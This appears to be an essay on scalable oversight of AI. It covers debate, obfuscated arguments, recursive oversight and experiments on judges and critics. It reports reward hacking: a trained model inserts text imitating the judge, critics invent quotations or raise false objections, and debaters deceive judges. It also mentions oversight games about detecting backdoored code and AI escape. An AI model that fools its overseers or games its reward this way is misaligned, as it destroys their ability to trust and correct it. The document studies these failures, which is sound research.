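*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. The dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, such as saying something vague and deciding later what it had meant, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. If the debaters were AIs, an opponent could prevent that kind of vagueness by questioning a copy of the AI saved when it made the statement, since the copy wouldn't know which meaning had later become convenient.

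Researchers found no way to stop one kind of cheating, the obfuscated argument. This is a long false argument in which nobody, not even the honest opponent, can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, and finding the divisors of a number like this is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no divisor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements must be false but doesn't know which. If Bob guesses, Alice splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a divisor. After about a thousand rounds they reach a single number. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it, almost certainly gets a remainder, and awards the debate to Alice.

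Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works for any false claim. Alice picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false, such as "the rope is under tension", and argues both that the statement is true and that, if it is true, so is the false claim. Exactly one of these must be wrong. Alice then splits each of them in the same way. After 20 rounds there are more than a million small claims, and only one of them is false. Bob doesn't know which one, so the judge almost certainly ends up at a true claim, whereas in the bank example 20 rounds led her to the mistake because Bob knew the balances.

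Bob would recognise a divisor of RSA-2048 at once but can't find one. The judge sees a long argument in which every step she checks is correct, one AI that trusts it, and Bob, who says there is a mistake somewhere. She would see exactly the same thing if the argument were sound and Bob were lying. Meno's question now applies to the argument instead of the answer, because she no longer has to recognise the right answer but does have to recognise an honest argument, and she has nothing to recognise it by.

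Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because she could learn that finding divisors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest debaters also needed long arguments that a single error could ruin. In two examples, the arguments already contained about 30 claims each with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of it.

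As far as Barnes and her colleagues could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to cryptography, though Barnes said in the comments on their post that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. If they are right, debate between real AIs would achieve much less than the theorem implies. Debaters with limited computing would let a judge settle only problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who can toss coins. She could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for mistakes, or if any false version of it would contain many.

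### Letting Bob be unsure

Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in advance. In the bank example, Alice would have to list all million balances. Bob could then go through the list and show the judge the first wrong entry, which would take about as much work as the original calculation. An honest AI can win this way with limited computing power, even against an opponent with vastly more. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI programmer would have to supply documentation that explained every piece of its code and answered every plausible criticism.

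Their newer method, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice go back to writing out only the disputed parts. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true, and Alice wins 0.1. When it is false, Alice loses 0.9. On average, Alice gains nothing. But if all ten parts are true and Alice knows it, the same bet wins 0.1 every time. So Bob loses nothing on average by saying "there's a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where" when it's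 true, but loses by saying it when Alice knows there is no mistake.

In the full method, Alice settles most of these bets against Bob's later estimates, and a human verdict settles the last one. Alice also has a better chance of an initial reward if the original answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that leave a lying Alice with almost nothing to gain from the bets. Finding them takes more computing than Alice uses, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ when Alice splits each claim into q parts. That term is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

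Bob could also use uncertainty to attack a true argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion holds only if 100 separate claims are all true. Bob could give each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true and still say the conclusion is certainly false, since 100 separate 1 per cent chances of error can add up to 100 per cent. Each estimate is so close to right that Alice wins almost nothing by betting against it.

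The method therefore guarantees success for a true argument only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't make much difference to the conclusion. The researchers measure stability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a 1 per cent chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of changing. For the argument with 100 essential claims, ρ is 100. Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug support it. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to change to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4.

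An unstable argument loses whether or not it is true. Without the stability condition, the method is therefore still sound but not complete, which is safer than being complete but not sound. It has much the same gap as the methods that rely on robust computations, since the claim that every clause of a contract is harmless isn't stable either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

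The first version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. Under the corrected theorem, an AI trained on the judge's verdicts does best by answering truthfully nearly all the time. The theorem still doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular question, so it is less helpful to an official who has only one plan to approve.

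### How experimenters know who was right

To find out whether judges choose the right side, experimenters need correct answers to score the verdicts against. In the sandwiching design of Bowman and colleagues, specialists supply these answers. But participants can score well without checking anything. Suppose they know the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and accept whatever the AI says about the rest, where it is right 80 per cent of the time. They will score 92 per cent even though they accept every wrong answer the AI gives to questions that are new to them.

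Most early debate experiments created the gap differently, by showing the debaters something that the judge couldn't see. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was the kind of six-pixel classifier that Guan and colleagues later used as an oracle, which is right about 59 per cent of the time when the pixels are random. In the debates, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was then right about 88.9 per cent of the pictures, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar could change the false digit during the game instead of naming it in advance. The liar did exploit the judge's worst weaknesses. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

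Experiments with text usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The experimenters usually choose the answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge is roughly in the position of someone who asks one persuasive chatbot for advice. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opposing AI must be helping them.

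### Debates about a hidden text

The early text experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly help judges choose the right answer. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates and better debaters. They hired half of New York University's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and asked people who hadn't seen the passage to judge. These judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater to get the same result.

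A year later, AI debaters were good enough to help the judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, compared with a baseline of 60 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*. Judges were more accurate when each debater used the most persuasive of several draft arguments, as one would expect if the truth is easier to argue for.

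But these debaters could quote the text, so a judge who didn't know why a character left home could settle the question by reading the sentence that explained it. When researchers let judges see the whole passage, the advantage of debate shrank. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Zachary Kenton tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AI models as judges and no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy, by a smaller margin than before, but it didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

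### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains some of these mixed results. Its experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One AI proposed a solution, and a copy of that AI, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker AI that could see the problem and the solution then judged whether the solution was correct. The experimenters did not assign either debater a side to defend. In the consultancy version, the same AI proposed a solution and argued for it without a critic.

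Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models tested. The judges' scores went up to 100 and gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by about 14 and 16 points for two pairs on the puzzles. For the third pair, on programming, it raised the score by 14 points with one set of instructions to the judge and 7 with another. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. For the other two pairs, debate made no significant difference.

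One of the successful judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging. This is fairly direct evidence against the dilemma, since the judge could rarely find the answer itself but got better at recognising a correct one when a critic told it where to look. A critic might, for example, supply an input that made a program fail.

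Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate didn't work, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict under consultancy, it had done its own checking 67 to 82 per cent of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent. An overseer may therefore check less when given a second opinion. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking always appeared together, and there were only five pairs, so it's hard to say which matters more.

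In the experiment, the critic's first statement produced all of the improvement, and verdicts hardly changed when the AIs went on to answer each other. This is convenient, because one critique takes less work than a debate. But in the theory, debate helps the judge only because the later rounds narrow a huge dispute down to one small point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges benefit from a critic, but provides little evidence about whether they can follow a dispute through 20 rounds.

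### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People often come to a debate with opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges with mainstream or sceptical views on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate with debate than with consultancy, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

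Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject; someone might think, for example, that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

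Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Debate helped people correct some of their mistakes, but they were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did have some idea of when to trust themselves. In a larger group that included people who later discussed their debate with others, people gave about a quarter of their verdicts with at least 85 per cent confidence, and 75 per cent of those verdicts were right.

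Irving and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge. Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into votes and found that debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 65.3 per cent when the votes of more confident people counted for more. Discussing the debate as a group before deciding didn't help further.

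The results for AI judges varied by model. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could have been due to chance. When the researchers gave Sonnet a false belief, it chose correctly 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 4 to 20 per cent. Evidently an AI judge can use a debate to find more reasons for what it already thinks, as people do.

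The people in this experiment had fewer ways to check what the AIs told them than the judges of programs had. A judge can check the claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through the program. The participants had no similar way to check an AI's claim that a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight, so they could only go by which AI sounded right, which again meant recognising the truth by its appearance.

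A judge who could not find the answer might still be able to decide the debate if liars sounded less convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that models argued more persuasively for the side they believed, which was measured by asking them which side they preferred. But the questions were subjective and had no correct answers. A model can also believe something false, and it would then argue persuasively for the wrong answer.

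### Training AIs to win debates

None of the AIs in these experiments had been trained on the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so it ultimately matters whether an AI earns more reward by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) suggests measuring this directly by comparing the two rewards.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran one of the first large tests. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solved about 67 per cent of the problems. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In debate training, a critic also attacked the solution before the judge decided, and the critic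 was rewarded if the judge rejected it. The same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Under ordinary training, the model's solutions improved at first, then got worse even as its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge. About a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or another participant. The judge checked less and less, and its comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate training, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's solutions stayed good. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for ordinary training and 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers.

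The difference between the peaks is small and matters less than what happened after them. Without the correct answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training and might stop long after the model had started to get worse. With debate, they could be less careful about the timing.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well an honest critic could explain a subtle mistake. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and accused the other player of misreading the question. Letting the other player reply made the judge more accurate again, so later rounds may be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

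Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

Another test bears directly on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned to do this slowly. The model could tell right from wrong, since it learned to classify solutions accurately when trained only for that, but this ability was not enough to make it persuasive.

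### A missing text and a missing concept

Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether people could judge an AI that thinks better than they do, but they knowingly tested an easier case, an AI that knows more. This case is easier because a judge who hasn't read a story already has all the concepts she needs to understand it, and a debater can give her the sentence she lacks.

A judge can sometimes decide a debate without understanding every concept in it. In one example, two AIs argue about a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. They eventually agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. But Alice, one of the AIs, denies that the free functor is therefore unique. The judge may have no idea what a functor is, but she can see that Alice has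 contradicted herself. Likewise, someone who has never heard of a blicket can work out that if every blicket is a wug, and this is a blicket, then it is a wug.

This works because the last disputed point is a matter of logic. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely use concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. Suppose two AIs disagree about whether a shadow on a lung scan is cancer, and they narrow the dispute to whether its edge is irregular. A radiologist who has looked at 50,000 scans may see at once that it is. The judge can see the edge just as clearly but doesn't know which kinds of unevenness matter. Splitting the question further won't help, because the radiologist doesn't reach her verdict by adding up smaller ones.

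Barnes and Christiano think such cases are common. Experts are often right to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They may trust a concept because it has worked for them many times, but they can't show that experience to a judge in a debate. If they have to argue without the concept, the argument becomes much longer and stops following their own reasoning, so they may not be able to find a mistake in it. On this account, obfuscated arguments work partly because the judge lacks the expert's concepts, which handicaps the honest debater as well.

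None of the experiments with AI debaters tests this case properly. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the human judges mostly lacked facts. The weaker models that judged programs and puzzles lacked skill, but they were often earlier or smaller versions of the models they judged and had probably learned much the same concepts. Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own judge and warn that the gap between people and a superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure. They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the gap at each step more like the one in their experiment.

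The physics debates of 2020 came closest to testing such a judge, because the judges knew less physics than the debaters and quoting a sentence could not close that gap. The researchers also found obfuscated arguments in those debates. Hiding a text from the judge is a good way to model someone who lacks evidence, such as an official who hasn't read the 10,000 documents behind a report, but a poor way to model someone who could read all of them and still not know what to look for.

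## Can a chain of checkers reach further than its first member?

An official who could read all 10,000 documents and still not know what to look for might manage with the help of AI assistants, if she could trust them. Recursive oversight tries to build that trust in stages. She starts with an assistant whose work she can check herself, uses it to check a more capable one, and repeats the process. The hope is that the last assistant can judge work far beyond what she could judge at the start.

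### Learning from a team of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI, and combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to produce in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes the AI a slightly better assistant, so the person and its copies can tackle slightly harder questions next time.

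At first the AI answers at random, so the overseer gets no useful help from it. It learns to imitate the simple answers she can give alone, then the ones she can give with simple help. The copies of the AI that help her needn't work together efficiently. As long as the team does any better than a single copy, the AI has something to learn from it.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five kinds of puzzle, using a short program instead of a person to split the questions. In one puzzle, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the AI has to say where an item ends up after, say, 40 moves. The program splits this into two questions about 20 moves, each of those into two about 10, and so on. The AI learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did from correct answers. For the table puzzle, it needed about 7,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas learning from correct answers took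 tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split the questions they care about.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to evaluation and call it recursive reward modelling. A person trains one assistant by rating its work, and that assistant then helps her rate the work of a more capable AI. In the paper's example, the more capable AI is being trained to write fantasy novels. The person would have to read a whole novel to give it a single rating, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel.

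### A report judged in three stages

Suppose an AI writes a 300-page report that advises a city to replace its trams with buses. The report makes ten main claims and cites ten sources for each. The official could train her checkers like this:

1. The source checker reads a sentence from a report and the passage it cites, and says whether the passage supports the sentence. She can rate its verdicts by reading both.
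2. The claim checker judges a claim such as "buses would save £20 million a year". She would struggle to rate its verdicts alone, but the source checker tells her which of the ten sources support the claim. She only has to decide whether those are enough.
3. The report checker says whether the ten claims justify the recommendation. The claim checker tells her which claims hold up, and she weighs them against each other.

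She can then use the report checker to train the AI that writes the reports, though she may never have read one in full. Socrates also led the boy through the geometry in steps small enough for the boy to judge.

The third stage is harder for her than the first. Christiano and colleagues work through a similar case, a choice between two designs for a public transport system. They split it into usefulness, cost and risk, then split usefulness into how well each design serves particular groups of passengers, and so on for several levels. They hope the AI will learn, from how a person combines the smaller answers, which risks people accept and how they weigh a saving now against a cost later. That could work if the official knows what she wants from a transport system, but otherwise splitting the question organizes her uncertainties without resolving them.

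### When is each check easier?

The chain works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps the overseer judge. Leike and colleagues expect this to hold often, because they assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They compare the chain to a proof by induction. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant lets her train another trustworthy one, then every assistant is trustworthy.

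The condition clearly holds for the source checker, since reading a passage is much easier than finding it among 10,000 documents. It fails for a bare yes or no, such as "yes, replace the trams", because judging that answer is as hard as working it out. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation too, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. Obfuscated arguments are an exception.

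Omissions are harder to deal with. Leike and colleagues warn that if no assistant checks some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction. The official could then make the same mistake as the conference organiser who forgot a speaker's wheelchair. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could propose the list of things to check while another looks for what is missing. If the second AI points out that the cheapest buses have steps, the official will see at once why that matters, but if it finds nothing to add, she has no quick way to confirm that the list is complete.

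### Judgements that need the whole in view

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it, a method they called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to hold. The researchers combined these estimates and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

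The researchers analysed 24 true claims and 25 false ones. When they chose the pass mark after seeing the results, the combined verdicts accepted ten true claims and only one false one, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about ten. A more ordinary rule passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. Under that rule, the verdicts accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones, and an acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.4. An overseer facing new claims couldn't use the answers to choose the pass mark, so 1.4 is probably closer to what she could expect.

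One problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. In eight of the nine false acceptances, they also failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. This was clear to anyone who read the whole review, but the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters and were hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

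Another review described a woman's run of bad luck in a way that made the film sound good, though no single sentence praised it. A judge who saw one sentence at a time would have had almost no evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Ought expected bigger arguments with more steps to better capture praise that is spread across sentences, but didn't test this.

Parts that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. One clause of a contract might let a supplier change the service at any time, while another, 80 pages later, commits the customer to five years of payments. Checkers who each see one clause will approve both. They could look at pairs instead, but a contract with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A lawyer who reads the whole contract doesn't need to go through all these combinations, because she remembers the first clause when she gets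 to the second.

Christiano and colleagues accept that splitting a problem can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They point out that the trained AI doesn't have to work the way its teachers did, and may learn shortcuts that consider the whole problem at once. This is a fair reply about efficiency but a less convincing one about accuracy, because the AI learns from answers its teachers reached by splitting, so its training doesn't reward it for noticing what they missed.

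### Critics of critics

An overseer can also judge someone else's judgement of a whole answer, instead of splitting the question into parts. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that each further level of criticism is easier still. The critic of a long proof has to find the steps that matter, and whoever judges the critique can then go straight to those steps.

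They first tested this on 32 graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some people answered the questions. Others critiqued two of those answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and chose an answer of their own. A third group also saw two of these critiques before choosing. In school mathematics, 66 per cent of the original answers were right, compared with 83 per cent after one level of critique, 91 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three. People spent about 15 minutes on each question at every level.

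Some of this improvement came from using more people. Two answers, two critiques and a final verdict take about as much work as five answers. A majority vote of five answers was right 82 per cent of the time, and a vote among critiques that took the same effort was right 87 per cent of the time. The second level therefore added four percentage points in mathematics beyond what voting could do, and nothing in Chinese reading. The third level improved the mathematics result by two questions out of 64.

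Next, people judged AI models that answered harder questions and criticised their own answers. On their own, people got 44 per cent of the mathematics questions right. When they compared answers from the larger model, they got 69 per cent right, more than the model's own 63 per cent. So they could often recognise a right answer they couldn't have produced. They got 70 per cent right with the model's critiques and 66 per cent with its critiques of critiques. This third level gave worse results than the second in three of the four combinations of model and subject, but only by one to three questions, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help further.

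The experiment also left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for comparing the levels, but it means the results can't show whether the chain would help with a question that the model never gets right.

The results for AI critics suggest that a chain of checkers might not reach further than its first member. When the model Qwen2.5 14B compared two answers, it gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time if both were right, 1 per cent if both were wrong, and 56 per cent, close to chance, if only one was right. Further levels of criticism didn't improve this, so such a chain mostly passes on whatever answers it receives. These were small models even in 2025, though, and some of the newer critics that Elasky and colleagues tested did help their judges.

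### Ten levels at 95 per cent

Even good checkers make mistakes, and a longer chain has more places for a mistake to occur. If a chain has ten levels, each right 95 per cent of the time and independent of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. For all ten to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

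Splitting a question into many parts at each level makes this worse. The tram report has 100 citations. If the source checker has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each one, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right about all of them. As with robust computations, mistakes matter much less for a claim that would still be supported if it lost two of its ten sources.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow or shrink along the chain. Their comparison with induction doesn't settle this, because induction requires every step to preserve trustworthiness. In the puzzle experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that a team was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than its assistants were on questions one level down, because the team needed several of their answers to be right at once.

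Redundancy can repair much of this damage. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an AI system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, and they counted a single wrong move as failure. They asked an AI for each move separately and kept asking until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. Their system completed the puzzle without an error.

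The calculation is simple if there is only one wrong answer to compete with the right one. If each vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with this probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 95 per cent and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote picks the right answer 99.985 per cent of the time. If every level of the ten-level chain voted like this, all ten would be right 99.85 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. But Meyerson and colleagues note that the method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. If p is only 40 per cent, the same vote picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, less often than a single vote would. They also took the list of steps as given, which the official with a tram report can't do.

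### When the checkers share a mistake

The formula assumes that the votes are independent, but different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

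For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models can cover most of the options between them. Still, the right answer was nearly always available, and counting votes often failed to pick it out. This raises Meno's question again, of how someone who doesn't know the answer can recognise it.

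Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a vote. Ten AI judges chose the better of two responses, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean identical errors. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula for the number of independent judges carrying the same amount of information is:

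n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these ten judges, the formula gives about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the result to five, because it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is less than five here.

Better judges don't necessarily solve this. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, especially if they came from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from one company. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones roughly doubled the independent information, but the combined vote was slightly less accurate than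 a vote among the best three (91.5 per cent compared with 93.3).

Shared mistakes do less harm to a chain than to a vote. If all ten levels failed on the same 5 per cent of cases, the whole chain would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if they failed independently. But adding more checkers like the existing ones would not improve it. In recursive oversight, later checkers also learn from earlier ones. If the source checker treats a press release as independent evidence for what the press release says, the claim checker will learn to accept claims that rest on press releases, and the report checker will learn to accept reports built on those claims. The official will see three levels of approval that all rest on the same mistake.

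To find such a mistake, she needs evidence from outside the chain. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, with known answers, to find the errors that the judges share. The official can easily make such examples for the source checker by reading some passages herself. For the report checker, she would need reports whose recommendations she already knows to be right or wrong, perhaps from cities that replaced their trams years ago.

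### Overseers who are 400 points behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, tries to calculate how far a chain could reach. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two players with equal ratings each win half their games, and a player rated 400 points below her opponent wins one game in 11.

The researchers paired AI models as overseers and opponents in four games. They gave each model a rating for each role in each game and compared those with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two AI responses. Then they fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the first overseer, using whatever number of steps worked best:

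| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two AIs is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one hidden opponent in a group, by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate implies that a judge this far behind would do hardly better than guessing, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The estimates for the other three games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

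Whether extra steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose neither side does, and skill at a game rises point for point with general ability. An overseer facing an AI 400 points above her succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If she instead oversees an AI 200 points above her, which then oversees the stronger one, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Both steps succeed only 6 per cent of the time, so the chain is worse than a single check.

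Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 600 points, because checking is much easier than cheating, and the AI is 1,200 points above her. A single check succeeds only 3 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into six steps of 200 points, each overseer is effectively 400 points ahead and wins ten times in 11, so all six checks succeed 56 per cent of the time. The chain therefore reaches much further than its first member could alone. With many more steps the chance falls, since each step can fail.

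These estimates depend on large assumptions. The models listed in an earlier account of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* spanned only 274 points in general rating, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the results for a gap of 400 assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements with the much stronger models of 2026. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to play a part, and an AI trained to win might play differently. The calculation also multiplies the steps together as if they were independent, and the researchers say that links between real steps could make errors better or worse.

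The most doubtful assumption may be that an AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once somebody has successfully overseen it. None of the four games tests this. An inspector who finds a backdoor in a program has prevented some harm but hasn't made the AI that wrote it any more honest, and at the next step of the chain that AI would be inspecting somebody else's code.

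## Does checking fail in exactly the cases that matter?

An overseer can catch most of an AI's mistakes and still miss the ones she most needed to catch. Her success rate is an average over everything she checks, and much of what people ask of an AI is routine. If her checks worked on familiar outputs but failed on new ones, a weaker form of Meno's dilemma would still hold, because the new outputs are the ones she couldn't have got elsewhere.

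### Where the missed errors are

As an invented example, suppose an overseer checks 20,000 outputs. Nine in ten are familiar kinds of work, where the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and she catches 95 per cent of its errors. The rest are new to her, and on those the AI is wrong 30 per cent of the time and she catches only half of its errors.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
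| Familiar work | 18,000 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| New work | 2,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,500 | 1,155 | 345 |

She catches 77 per cent of all errors, but 87 per cent of the errors she misses are in the new work. If she accepts every correct output, about one in 380 of the familiar outputs she accepts is wrong, compared with more than one in six of the new ones.

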